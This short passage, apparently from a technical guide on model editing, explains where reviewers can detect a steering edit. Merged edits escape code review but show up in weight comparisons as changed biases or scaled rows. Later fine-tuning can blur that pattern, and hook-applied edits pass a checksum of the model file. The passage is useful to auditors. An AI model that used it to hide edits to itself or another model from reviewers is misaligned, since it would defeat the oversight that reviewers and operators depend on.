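Merging also changes where a reviewer can find the edit. The serving code for a merged model looks the same as for the original, so someone who checks only the code and prompts won't notice the edit. Comparing the weights with the original checkpoint reveals it. An added vector appears as a new or changed bias, and a scaling vector appears as rows or columns that are each a fixed multiple of the original, apart from rounding. Later fine-tuning can obscure this pattern. If a hook applies the edit instead, the weights match the original exactly, so a checksum of the model file would not detect the edit.
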